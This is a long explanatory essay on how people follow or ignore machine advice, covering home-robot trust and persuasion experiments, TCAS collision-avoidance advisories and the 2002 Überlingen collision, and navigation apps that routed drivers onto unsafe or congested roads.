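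If these beliefs had determined people's decisions, the shift in blame would have reduced the share who followed the robot by about 15 percentage points. The share actually fell by 10 or 11 points, so the explanation may well have helped a little. However, participants chose a time before they gave a reason, so some may have picked a reason to fit their choice.

### What a wrong record could do

Wang and colleagues describe their result as a tendency to overtrust the robot. But the video never shows which time was correct, so we can't tell whether anyone relied on the robot too much. An electronic schedule is often more reliable than memory, and with many medicines an hour makes little difference. The participants had also only heard a fictional user say 5 pm, and it is easier to doubt a stranger's memory than one's own.

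Some participants distrusted the record but followed it anyway, which is more worrying. Twelve of the 35 who thought somebody else had altered the information still chose the robot's time, as did 16 of the 35 who blamed a fault in the robot. The sensible response is to read the label on the packet or phone the pharmacy, but participants who wanted to do that could only choose "other" on the questionnaire.

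Other mistakes in a record could do far more harm than an hour's error. A user who believes the record will take a medicine twice if it wrongly shows a missed dose, and will go without if it wrongly shows that the dose was taken. The robot will also repeat a wrong entry in a schedule every day until somebody corrects it.

Wang and colleagues point out that several people in a household may be able to edit the record. A child could change it by accident, or an abusive partner on purpose. The researchers want controls that stop one person from changing another's settings, but they doubt that the strict rules used in factories would be practical at home.

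Transparency would protect people better if it came earlier. In the video, the robot explained itself only after the user objected, and a user who had forgotten the right time would not have objected. A robot could instead announce that somebody had changed the schedule and ask the user to confirm the new time before using it, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Warnings that people ignore

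A robot's warning that the oven is on protects people only if someone turns the oven off. If a robot notices 95% of ovens left on and its owner acts on 60% of its warnings, the warnings prevent 57% of these hazards. A sensor that noticed 99% would raise this only to 59%, but if the owner acted on 80% of the warnings, the robot would prevent 76% with its original sensor.

In *How a Robot’s Social Credibility Affects Safety Performance?*, Holthaus, Menon and Amirabdollahian argue that a robot's safety depends partly on its social behaviour. They call a robot socially credible if that behaviour is consistent and suits its surroundings and task. People may switch off a machine that annoys them even when they know it is useful. The researchers cite a study in which drivers switched off a device that warned them about their speed, even though they acknowledged that the warnings made driving safer.

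Holthaus and colleagues tested their idea on 30 people in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a four-bedroom home near the campus. Participants sat in the living room solving Sudoku puzzles, which gave them a reason to ignore interruptions. A mobile robot inspected the house and came back with four warnings. It warned first that the oven was on, then twice about power sockets in the kitchen, and finally that a second robot was overheating in the bedroom. Participants knew the robot could sense whether the oven and sockets were on, and the researchers had told them they could choose whether to respond.

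With half the participants, the robot approached from the front with its head up and said "Excuse me?" With the others, it passed too close, came up from behind with its head down and said "Hey!" It used the same wording for the warnings in both groups.

People tended to respond more to the polite robot, especially at the second warning about the sockets, when fewer people responded overall. Participants with the polite robot almost always dealt with the hazard once they had stood up. Some with the rude robot went to look but left the appliance on, and those who switched off the sockets took longer on average. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Holthaus and colleagues present them only as a trend from a preliminary study.

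The researchers think that a robot's politeness matters most for hazards that don't seem very dangerous. Participants considered the oven more dangerous than the sockets, and people will probably deal with an obvious danger even if a robot is rude about it. If so, politeness would be most useful for warning people about hazards they underestimate, but it would also be useful for nagging them about things that hardly matter. A socket that is switched on is seldom dangerous, so participants who stayed with their puzzles may have made a reasonable choice.

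The oven really was on, which makes this one of the few experiments on home robots with a physical hazard. But a researcher was watching the oven on camera, and the second robot's overheating was fake.

### Faulty robots and imaginary supplements

A robot can also keep its influence when it should lose it. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, the 2015 experiment by Salem, Lakatos and colleagues mentioned earlier, found that people obeyed a home robot's odd requests just as readily when it had been making mistakes.

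Holthaus and colleagues note that the type of request did affect whether people obeyed. So the participants seem to have paid more attention to what the robot asked them to do than to how well it had been working. Judging the request itself is a good way to avoid requests that are obviously harmful, but it is much less useful for medical advice, where a wrong recommendation can look exactly like a right one and the robot's record may be the only warning sign.

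Researchers can't easily test whether people obey wrong medical advice, because participants who obeyed might fall ill. Giorgi, Minutolo and colleagues (2023), in *I am Robot, Your Health Adviser for Older Adults*, avoided this problem by using imaginary supplements. They invited 30 people aged 60 to 80 to a University of Plymouth laboratory that looks like a living room. Participants ticked any symptoms they had felt in the past week. An actor posing as a pharmacy assistant then gave them two coloured boxes, said each contained a supplement, and told them to ask a Nao robot what the supplements were for and how to take them. The actor described the robot as a professional health adviser and told participants not to swallow anything.

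The robot answered questions about the two boxes for all 30 participants, and it also told 15 of them to fetch a third box from the cabinet because of the symptoms they had ticked. Trust in the robot's advice on supplements was moderate beforehand and hardly changed in either group, although the researchers had expected people to prefer a robot that only gave information.

The 15 people who received the extra recommendation agreed, on average, that they would have taken the supplement if it had been real. Giorgi and colleagues count this as compliance and conclude that higher trust led to more of it. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because the researchers only compared the group's average answers and did not test whether the people who trusted the robot more were also more willing to obey it. What people say they would do with an imaginary supplement is also weak evidence of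 what they would do with a real one, since people in other experiments followed advice they said they distrusted.

The researchers also asked whether participants would trust a robot's advice on prescription medicines. In the group that received only information, trust fell from 4.5 to 3.5 out of 7 after they met the robot. In the group that received recommendations, it fell by about half a point, which was not significant. Giorgi and colleagues suggest that making recommendations limited the loss of trust, but the difference between the groups was not significant either. A simpler reading is that talking to a robot about vitamins made people slightly less keen to ask it about serious illness.

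Giorgi and colleagues cite a study of children in hospital with type 1 diabetes. More than 90% found it acceptable for a robot to advise them about their blood sugar levels, but fewer accepted a robot calculating insulin doses. The supplement experiment didn't include deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether older people would have noticed it.

### Talking people out of risks

*Robots to the Rescue* (Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues, 2025) measured what people did, though they risked only a small prize. In the study, 172 students played a computer game in which each click inflated a balloon and earned a penny. Players could collect the money at any point, but if the balloon burst first, they lost what it had earned. Each student played with 30 balloons, and their total winnings became tickets in a raffle for £10 vouchers.

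Some students played alone. Others played beside Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.21 metres tall, which either encouraged them to take more risk ("Why did you stop pumping?") or cautioned them ("I think you are risking too much").

Students with the discouraging robot pumped about 37% less than those who played alone, burst about a third fewer balloons and won about 36% less money. The encouraging robot had no significant effect. The students who played alone described themselves as more willing to take risks, which could have exaggerated the effect of discouragement, but the effect remained when the researchers adjusted for this.

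Gummerum and colleagues present the result as promising for programmes against gambling, dangerous driving and drug use. In the game itself, though, the discouraging robot was giving bad advice. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any point up to about 128 pumps, so someone who planned to stop after $n$ pumps would win, on average,

$$\frac{n(128-n)}{128}$$

pence per balloon. This is highest at 64 pumps, where it comes to 32 pence. A player who always aimed for 64 would average about 48 pumps, because half the balloons would burst on the way. The published differences between the groups imply that students on their own averaged roughly 39 pumps and those with the discouraging robot roughly 24. So the students were already too cautious, and the robot made them more so. The encouraging robot was mostly pushing them towards the better strategy, and they took little notice.

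The students didn't know the odds, so they could hardly have worked this out. But the experiment measured how easily a robot can make people cautious, whether or not caution is good for them. In a car, it usually would be. A robot might also make people less cautious, since Gummerum and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which an encouraging robot made people take more risks in the same game.

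Students who had a higher opinion of the discouraging robot also pumped less. They gave their opinions after the game, so it isn't clear whether liking the robot made them obey it or obeying it made them like it.

### Hedges, authority and attention

Designers can change how a robot gives advice without changing the advice. Cristen Torrey, then at Carnegie Mellon University, watched expert bakers help beginners and noticed that likeable experts hedged with words such as "maybe". Laursen reports in *Polite Robot Overlords Will Be More Persuasive* that Torrey then filmed robots and people advising actors who were pretending to learn to bake. Volunteers who watched the videos thought advisers who hedged were more competent, more likeable and less controlling, and the effect was stronger for robots than for people. Conversational fillers also helped, but combining them with hedges was no better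 than using either alone.

The volunteers were rating advice to somebody else about cupcakes, so the study doesn't show that hedging makes people follow advice. Blunter language may suit some situations better. In *What a Thing to Say!*, Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024) found that when a robot refused a request, people considered direct, formal politeness more effective and appropriate than indirect, informal politeness. A robot warning of a fire also has reason to be direct, because "maybe you could check the oven" is easy to put off.

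In a 2021 experiment by Saunderson and Nejat, a robot that offered help with attention and memory tasks was more persuasive as a peer than as an authority figure. This counts against Wagner's view that a guide robot should be authoritative, although people may want different things from a robot in a burning building than from one helping with a memory task.

Attentive behaviour can make people follow a robot that is wrong. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had 80 students take turns with a robot dog to search an outdoor area for cubes that would help decipher a code. A hidden operator made the dog find useful cubes for some students and mostly fail for others. With half of each group, the dog also followed the students around, danced when they found a useful cube and hung its head when they didn't. With the other half, it kept its distance and ignored how they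 were doing.

Each student then solved nine visual puzzles with the same dog, which walked to one of four answers before the student chose. It was right about the first three puzzles, which were easy, and wrong about five of the harder ones. The researchers counted how often students chose the dog's wrong answer.

When the dog had been bad at finding cubes, students followed its wrong answers more often if it had been attentive than if it had been aloof. They followed the attentive but incompetent dog about as often as the competent one. In interviews, 68% of the students who had worked with the attentive, incompetent dog described high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those who had worked with the aloof, incompetent one. One student said the dog "made me feel that I could count on it".

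The effect on behaviour was only just significant, so the experiment needs repeating. Still, it is unusual in measuring overreliance directly, and it found that a friendly dog could increase overreliance. The students had no good reason to think that a dog that danced for them was better at puzzles. The competent dog's influence is also questionable, because finding cubes is poor evidence of skill at abstract reasoning. The researchers had warned everyone before both tasks that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes.

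Manor and colleagues think designers could use the result. They suggest that a warehouse robot arm could lean towards a worker and make cheerful gestures so that the worker keeps trusting it despite occasional errors. This would help if the worker was about to stop using a good machine. If the arm's errors could injure someone, it would be better for the worker to become more careful after each one. Wrong answers in the experiment had no consequences for the students.

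### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Expressiveness doesn't always protect a robot from the effects of its mistakes. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of the Pepper robot. The expressive one made eye contact, nodded and gestured, while the other said the same things without moving. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with one version, which a hidden operator controlled. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the procedure.

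After some small talk, each man chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and the robot argued for one he hadn't chosen. He also ranked five paintings, heard the robot's opinion and could then change his ranking. The robot behaved sensibly in the first two rounds, but in the third it made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons and interrupted.

The robot's influence over the men's choices fell by more than half, and their trust fell sharply with both versions. The researchers also measured brain activity and oxytocin, a hormone associated with bonding. When the expressive robot made mistakes, men with more oxytocin trusted it less and took its advice less often. The researchers suggest that the hormone was a sign of vigilance towards a partner who had broken social rules.

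Drexel University's headline implies that mistakes damage trust more when a robot is expressive, and the paper's abstract also calls an expressive robot's errors "disproportionately damaging to trust". The evidence for this seems to come mainly from links between brain activity, hormones, trust and behaviour, some of which the researchers describe as exploratory. The same team writes in *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) that errors reduced trust and influence with either robot, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. The article also notes that all participants were young men and that the team tested only one robot design.

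The robot dog and Pepper made different kinds of mistakes, which may explain why they seem to support opposite conclusions about charm. The dog was bad at finding cubes but remained friendly throughout. Pepper interrupted people and talked nonsense, which spoiled the behaviour that was supposed to make it appealing. People may therefore tolerate incompetence from a friendly robot more readily than rudeness. In a home, incompetence is the more dangerous of the two, because a friendly robot can still read out the wrong dose.

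It was also reasonable for the men to listen to Pepper less once its arguments stopped making sense. A designer who tried to prevent every loss of influence would be trying to remove a useful reaction. The experiment doesn't show whether the men made better choices as a result, because there is no correct ranking of paintings and the island scenario was hypothetical.

### The same manner for right and wrong advice

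A manner that makes people heed a robot's correct warnings can also make them heed its wrong ones, because people can't judge from the manner whether the robot is right. In the drone simulation, humanlike behaviour made little difference to how often people deferred to the robot, but where manner does affect this, designers have to decide how persuasive a robot should be.

Suppose that a friendlier manner makes people accept an additional share $d$ of the robot's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. As before, $q$ is the robot's chance of being right, and $F$ and $R$ are the costs of wrongly following and wrongly refusing. The friendlier manner does more good than harm when $qdR>(1-q)dF$, or

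$$\frac{q}{1-q}>\frac{F}{R}.$$

A false alarm about an oven means an unnecessary walk to the kitchen, while ignoring a true one could mean losing the house. If ignoring a true alarm is 1,000 times as bad as responding to a false one, making the robot more persuasive is worthwhile even when only one warning in 100 is right, though in practice people would soon stop listening to such a robot. With a pill, following a wrong reminder may be worse than ignoring a right one. If an extra dose is ten times as bad as a missed one, making the robot more persuasive is worthwhile only if its reminders are right more than 91% of the time.

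The relevant $q$ is also lower than the robot's overall accuracy, because changing the robot's manner affects only people who would otherwise have refused its advice, and advisers are usually right less often when people disagree with them.

A home robot should adapt its manner to the situation. It could be insistent about the oven, where checking is easy and safe, and tentative about a disputed pill, asking the user to look at the packet before swallowing anything. Hedging would then be informative as well as polite, because people would learn that "maybe" meant the robot was unsure. In the baking videos and the other experiments on manner, the researchers chose how the robot behaved without regard to whether its advice was likely to be right, so people couldn't learn this.

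## Collision-avoidance systems that tell pilots to climb or descend

Airline pilots have worked for decades with the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), a machine adviser that gives them only seconds to act and no reasons for its instructions. TCAS is mandatory worldwide on large passenger and cargo aircraft (Londner and Moss, 2017, *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*). When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb, climb", which a pilot normally carries out by hand.

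International rules now require pilots to follow a collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb or descend, even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite. Regulators made this rule explicit after a collision in which one crew followed the system and the other followed the controller.

### How TCAS chooses its advice

About once a second, TCAS sends out a radio signal that triggers replies from the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before each reply gives the other aircraft's distance, and the reply itself contains its altitude. By comparing successive replies, TCAS works out how fast the two aircraft are closing, and from this it estimates the time until they are closest:

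$$\text{time to closest approach}\approx\frac{\text{range}}{\text{closing speed}}.$$

Two airliners flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 900 knots, so if they are 5 nautical miles apart, they have 20 seconds before they meet. An aircraft overtaking another by 150 knots would take two minutes to cover the same 5 miles, so time is a better trigger for a warning than distance. TCAS does a similar calculation with the difference in altitude.

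TCAS also reacts to short distances, because when two aircraft are close together and closing slowly, the estimated time to closest approach can be long even though a slight turn could bring them together immediately. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, gave the thresholds in slides it presented in 2024. A traffic alert ("traffic, traffic") comes 20 to 48 seconds before the estimated closest approach, or when the other aircraft is within 0.3 to 1.3 nautical miles. It helps pilots look for the other aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre in response to it. The resolution advisory follows at 15 to 35 seconds, or within 0.2 to 1.1 nautical miles.

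TCAS chooses an advisory by projecting both flight paths and comparing how much vertical separation a climb or a descent would produce. It assumes that the pilot will react within five seconds and then accelerate up or down at a quarter of the force of gravity. If the other aircraft also has TCAS, the two systems coordinate by radio. When one selects a climb, it sends a message that stops the other from doing the same. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the system on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Each crew hears only the instruction for its own aircraft.

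A newer system, ACAS X, gives pilots the same kinds of instruction but chooses them differently. Engineers first assign costs to outcomes, with a very high cost for a near-collision and low costs for disturbing the pilots or reversing earlier advice. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach and calculates the expected cost $Q(s,a)$ of giving advice $a$ in every situation $s$. The aircraft carries the results as a large table. In flight, the system estimates the probability $b(s)$ of each situation, since its measurements are imperfect, and selects the advice with the lowest expected cost:

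$$a^*=\arg\min_a\sum_s b(s)\,Q(s,a).$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 5 to an advisory. If the risk of collision is 1 in 1,000 without advice and 1 in 10,000 with a climb, the expected penalty is 10 without an advisory and 1 + 5 = 6 with one, so the system issues the advisory. If the risk without advice is only 1 in 5,000, the expected penalty without an advisory is 2, so the system doesn't issue one. This should reduce needless advisories, but the table's reliability depends on its assumptions, including those about how pilots will respond. Londner and Moss found that standard models of pilots can underestimate the risk of collision because they assume that pilots are equally likely to respond in every encounter.

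### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, directed by a single controller in Zurich whose colleague had gone to rest. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute before the collision.

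| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Pilot starts to descend; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend" |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
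| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. Three seconds after the advisory, a copilot who had no official role on the flight said, "It says: climb." The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot at the controls then pulled back on the column, which stopped the descent from getting steeper. But the controller repeated his instruction and told the crew the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. Two seconds later the pilot pushed the column forward again. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

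The controller didn't know about either advisory. TCAS had not issued them when he first spoke, and the Boeing's crew reported theirs only 13 seconds before the collision.

The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew followed his instruction even after TCAS told them to climb. The BFU also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory regulations and manuals on TCAS. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, a history published by an aviation company, the TCAS pilot guide described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which could reasonably suggest that the controller's instructions took priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted the procedure differently because the international rules were ambiguous.

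The Tupolev's pilots had all received TCAS training within the previous two years, so they were not new to the system. However, none of them had practised realistic full flights in a simulator, as the Boeing's pilots regularly did. The rules were contradictory and a manoeuvre was already under way when the advisory sounded, so their trust in a human controller who could see all the traffic on his radar was understandable. It was still the wrong choice, because only TCAS had coordinated its instruction with the Boeing.

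A similar failure had nearly caused a collision over Japan 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a controller meant to tell a Japan Airlines DC-10 to descend but gave the instruction to a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 instead. TCAS told the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's captain followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. He avoided the DC-10 only by diving beneath it at the last moment, which injured about 100 people on the 747.

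Specialists in Europe also knew about the danger. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, was still preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) when the aircraft collided over Überlingen. *ACAS Bulletin 1* urges all crews to follow advisories, and its first example is a controller's instruction that contradicted an advisory.

### When one pilot's judgement is the hazard

The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed its TCAS advisory to descend, while the Tupolev's crew also descended, following the controller's instruction instead of its TCAS advisory to climb. If either crew had ignored its instructions and stayed level at 36,000 feet, the other aircraft would have passed about 1,100 feet below.

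Suppose two aircraft start at the same height, TCAS tells one to climb and the other to descend, and any pilot who manoeuvres climbs or descends 500 feet before the aircraft meet. An aircraft covers this height in 20 seconds at 1,500 feet per minute, the usual rate for a TCAS instruction. The table shows how far apart the aircraft will be.

| | Other pilot follows | Other pilot stays level | Other pilot reverses the advice |
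|---|---|---|---|
| **Pilot follows** | 1,000 feet | 500 feet | 0 feet |
| **Pilot stays level** | 500 feet | 0 feet | 500 feet |
| **Pilot reverses the advice** | 0 feet | 500 feet | 1,000 feet |

If the other pilot follows their advisory with probability $f$, stays level with probability $l$ and reverses it with probability $r$, then following yours gives an average separation of $1000f+500l$ feet, while reversing yours gives $500l+1000r$ feet. Following is therefore better than reversing whenever $f>r$, and better than staying level whenever $r$ is below one half.

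TCAS advice is good mainly because the other pilot is likely to follow theirs, since neither climbing nor descending is right in itself. In the earlier rule for disagreements, a person compared their own accuracy with the adviser's, and the right answer didn't depend on what anyone else did. A pilot's own skill isn't part of the calculation here, because even a pilot with excellent judgement may decide to descend when TCAS has just told the other aircraft to do the same. A rule that requires everyone to comply gives each pilot good reason to expect that the other will.

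For the same reason, a controller's late instruction is dangerous even if it would have been sensible a minute earlier. Any instruction that reaches only one crew can undo the coordination.

TCAS can partly adapt when one crew disobeys it by reversing its advice to the other crew. It didn't do this over Überlingen, where both aircraft were descending and it told the Boeing's crew to descend faster and the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. According to the FAA's booklet *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1*, a later version improves the logic for reversing advice when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. Europe has since made that version mandatory.

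### The rule and its exceptions

Four months after the collision, EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2002) said pilots should follow the resolution advisory as accurately as possible, notify the controller as soon as possible, and return promptly to their cleared altitude afterwards. Japan had already asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, to give advisories priority over controllers, and the German investigators recommended the same. According to MiGFlug, ICAO gave advisories priority in November 2003.

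Current guidance from EUROCONTROL and IATA, the airlines' trade association, tells pilots to follow the advisory "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction (*Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*). *Resolution advisories* (2025), from the Swiss aviation regulator FOCA, also says that pilots must respond immediately. Once a pilot reports an advisory, controllers must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot says that the conflict is over.

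*Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* confirms that pilots may still refuse an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. For example, a warning that the aircraft is about to stall or hit the ground takes priority. Londner and Moss reported a broader exception in the United States as of 2017, which let crews decline an advisory if they had definitely seen the other aircraft and could keep safely clear of it. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

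If the pilot stays level, the American exception is less dangerous than it might seem, because the other aircraft can still create some separation. But pilots may look at the wrong aircraft or misjudge its height, especially at night. Fifty-six seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's commander said that the Boeing was "in sight".

### How often pilots follow the advice

The most detailed recent figures come from radar data on a year of flights in the busiest part of European airspace. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. They scored the pilots' responses in two ways, leaving out those they couldn't assess.

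| Response after eight seconds | Strict scoring | Scoring that allows for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 38% | 55% |
| Right direction, but too weak | 24% (includes no response) | 31% |
| No response | | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The two methods differ widely on how often pilots did the opposite of what TCAS advised. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS tells the pilot to level off. A pilot who reacts after five seconds and then slows the climb at the expected rate will still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute at the eighth second. The strict method can count this as an opposite response, even though the pilot responded just as TCAS assumes. Michalski and Drozdowski acknowledge that the strict method probably overcounts opposite responses, and the 1% figure is much more believable.

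Even under the more generous scoring, pilots followed only about a third of the advisories to climb or descend. All nine opposite responses in the 1% figure were to these advisories, so pilots did the opposite of what they were told in about 3% of them. Among 38 aircraft that were flying level, as both aircraft over Überlingen had been, two followed correctly within eight seconds and 24 showed no response. Some of those pilots may just have been slow, since someone who started two or three seconds late would hardly have changed the aircraft's vertical speed by then.

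An Airbus article on functions that help pilots with advisories cites a EUROCONTROL finding that pilots don't follow them correctly in more than 40% of cases. This is consistent with the radar study, but not all of these incorrect responses were rejections of the advice. With the more generous scoring, about 10% made no response or went the other way, and most of the rest did roughly what TCAS advised but too weakly.

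The consequences of pilots' responses are harder to measure. Where aircraft passed within a mile of each other after an advisory to descend, the average vertical gap was 393 feet for pilots who followed it and 250 feet for those who made no response. For the one pilot who did the opposite, the gap was 69 feet. The averages come from five and nine cases, so they only suggest that following the advisory increases vertical separation, as one would expect.

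American radar data also show low compliance. Londner and Moss cite a study that found pilots complied with 41% of advisories to climb and 59% of those to descend. In their own analysis of nearly 81,000 encounters, they counted pilots as complying if they reached just 400 feet per minute, about a quarter of the rate TCAS specifies, in the right direction within 15 seconds. Two of the best predictors of compliance were whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's current direction and whether the aircraft was approaching one of two parallel runways.

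### Why pilots don't follow

Radar can't show what pilots were thinking, and *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* says researchers need to study the reasons separately. EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who reported that 15% of advisories were not followed and that 6% of responses were in the opposite direction. The most common reason for not following an advisory, in 45% of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. The FAA guidance also mentions pilots' reluctance to depart from a controller's clearance and their fear of later scrutiny.

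Pilots also have some reason to think an advisory is unnecessary, because TCAS has no information about where they intend to level off. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute and its pilot plans to stop 1,000 feet below another aircraft. With a 35-second threshold, TCAS will issue an advisory when the gap is about 1,225 feet, even if the pilot is about to level off as planned. About two-thirds of the advisories in the European study were instructions to level off, and most such advisories arise this way.

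Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of American advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, and 12% came during approaches to parallel runways, though the two groups may overlap. Some pilots who don't comply are therefore rejecting advice they don't need, and in a few cases they may be right to, so low compliance doesn't mean that pilots are constantly avoiding collisions by luck.

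A pilot can't reliably tell in the time available which advisories are needless. Levelling off a few seconds early does almost no harm, while wrongly ignoring an advisory can kill everyone on two aircraft. A pilot who overreacts to an advisory with a violent manoeuvre can injure passengers or take the aircraft towards a third one, but that risk is a reason to fly the advisory accurately rather than ignore it.

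Experience won't teach pilots to follow advisories. The European data contain 1,256 initial advisories in about nine million flight hours, or roughly one every 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years. A pilot who ignores an advisory will nearly always land safely and may conclude that ignoring it was sensible.

### Clearer words and better training

Some pilots did the opposite of what TCAS advised because they misunderstood it. An older advisory, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly. *TCAS II version 7.1* describes many cases in which pilots did the reverse. Learmount reports in *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* that the pilot of an Airbus A319 responded by climbing much faster and nearly collided with another aircraft. Version 7.1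 of TCAS II replaced the phrase with "level off, level off". A rule requiring compliance cannot help a pilot who is trying to comply but has misunderstood the instruction.

Training seems to help too. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68% of test runs, although on average they complied for 96.6% of the time an advisory lasted. A training programme improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Practising an expected climb in a calm simulator prepares pilots poorly for an unexpected one that contradicts a controller. EUROCONTROL recommends regular simulator sessions with realistic scenarios that pilots don't know about in advance.

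Airlines don't always provide this training. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that airlines train pilots only around 30% of the time on rarer, more demanding advisories, such as climbing through the other aircraft's altitude. About 5% of pilots involved in non-compliance said they had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Airlines can also use flight recordings to show crews how they responded. IATA planned to add the more generous radar score to its data service for airlines in 2025, which would let them see how well their crews comply.

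### Aircraft that follow the advice themselves

*Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, a news report, says Airbus equipped the A380 and A350 to fly the required climb or descent without any action by the pilot, partly because it worried that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly. The pilot can still disconnect the autopilot and take over. On the ten-level scale of automation, this moves TCAS beyond level five, because the aircraft acts without waiting for approval.

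Airbus also offers a function that reduces the number of advisories by making the autopilot approach its target altitude more gently when traffic is nearby. This may be as valuable as automating the response, since pilots who receive fewer needless advisories have less reason to doubt the next one.

Automation should help most with the weak and late responses that make up most non-compliance in the radar data, but pilots may still disagree with the system. In Pritchett and Fleming's tests, an automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the share of time that pilots complied with advisories to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. They don't explain why in their published summary. A coordinated manoeuvre looks most like a mistake when the aircraft starts to climb towards the traffic the pilots are trying to avoid, so they may have taken over at that point.

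Automation also can't help if the system is off. In a 14-day sample of about 122,000 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 1.4% had no working TCAS and another 0.6% had it set to give traffic alerts but no resolution advisories. If these aircraft have working transponders, TCAS on another aircraft can still issue advice about them, but it can't coordinate a manoeuvre with them, so the other crew could choose the same direction.

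## Navigation devices that have sent drivers into danger

An airline pilot might get an urgent instruction from a collision-avoidance system once in nine years, and has trained for it. Drivers get instructions from a navigation device at every junction, usually without any training, and no rule requires them to obey. The device is nearly always right, or at least harmless, but some drivers have followed wrong directions into a swamp, along a railway line and apparently off the edge of a collapsed bridge.

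### How a route goes wrong

A navigation device stores roads as short segments that meet at junctions. It divides the length of each segment by the expected speed to get a travel time, then looks for the chain of segments with the lowest total. If segment $i$ has length $\ell_i$ and expected speed $v_i$, the total is

$$T=\sum_i\frac{\ell_i}{v_i}.$$

The textbook method for finding the fastest route works outwards from the starting point, always extending the partial route with the shortest travel time so far, until it reaches the destination. Commercial systems use faster versions and adjust the speeds for traffic. Google Maps combines anonymous data from users' phones with information from partners such as government agencies, according to Kurir's *Haos zbog jedne greške na Google Maps-u*, a Serbian news report.

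Navigation software finds the fastest route on its map even if the map is wrong. Suppose the main road home is 60 kilometres long and takes 36 minutes at 100 km/h, while a dirt track across the desert is only 20 kilometres long. If the map doesn't record the track's surface and the software assumes a speed of 50 km/h, it will estimate 24 minutes for the track and suggest it as a shortcut. At a more realistic 15 km/h, the track takes 80 minutes, if the car gets through at all. On 19 November 2023, Google Maps suggested a dirt track in the Mojave Desert as a shortcut to people driving home from Las Vegas, as Pujol (2026) recounts in *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*. Google apologised, but a sheriff in Arizona warned people about the app again in summer 2026.

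A collapsed bridge stays in the route calculation with its old length and speed until somebody deletes it. The device picks the route with the lowest total travel time, so it is likely to send some drivers down a bad road that the map wrongly shows as fast. The opposite error, showing a good road as slow, only makes drivers go another way. The device announces the turn in the same voice whether the road is a motorway or a track that nobody has checked for years.

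Navigation apps can also make the opposite error and mark an open road as closed. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed part of the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and sent traffic down a winding single-track road between Dunkeld and Pitlochry. Cars, caravans and a coach met head-on and had to reverse, and a ten-minute drive took up to 45 minutes. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that people in three villages couldn't get out, and *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes days of major traffic problems. Transport Scotland told drivers that the A9 was open. Google blamed a technical problem and removed the false closure.

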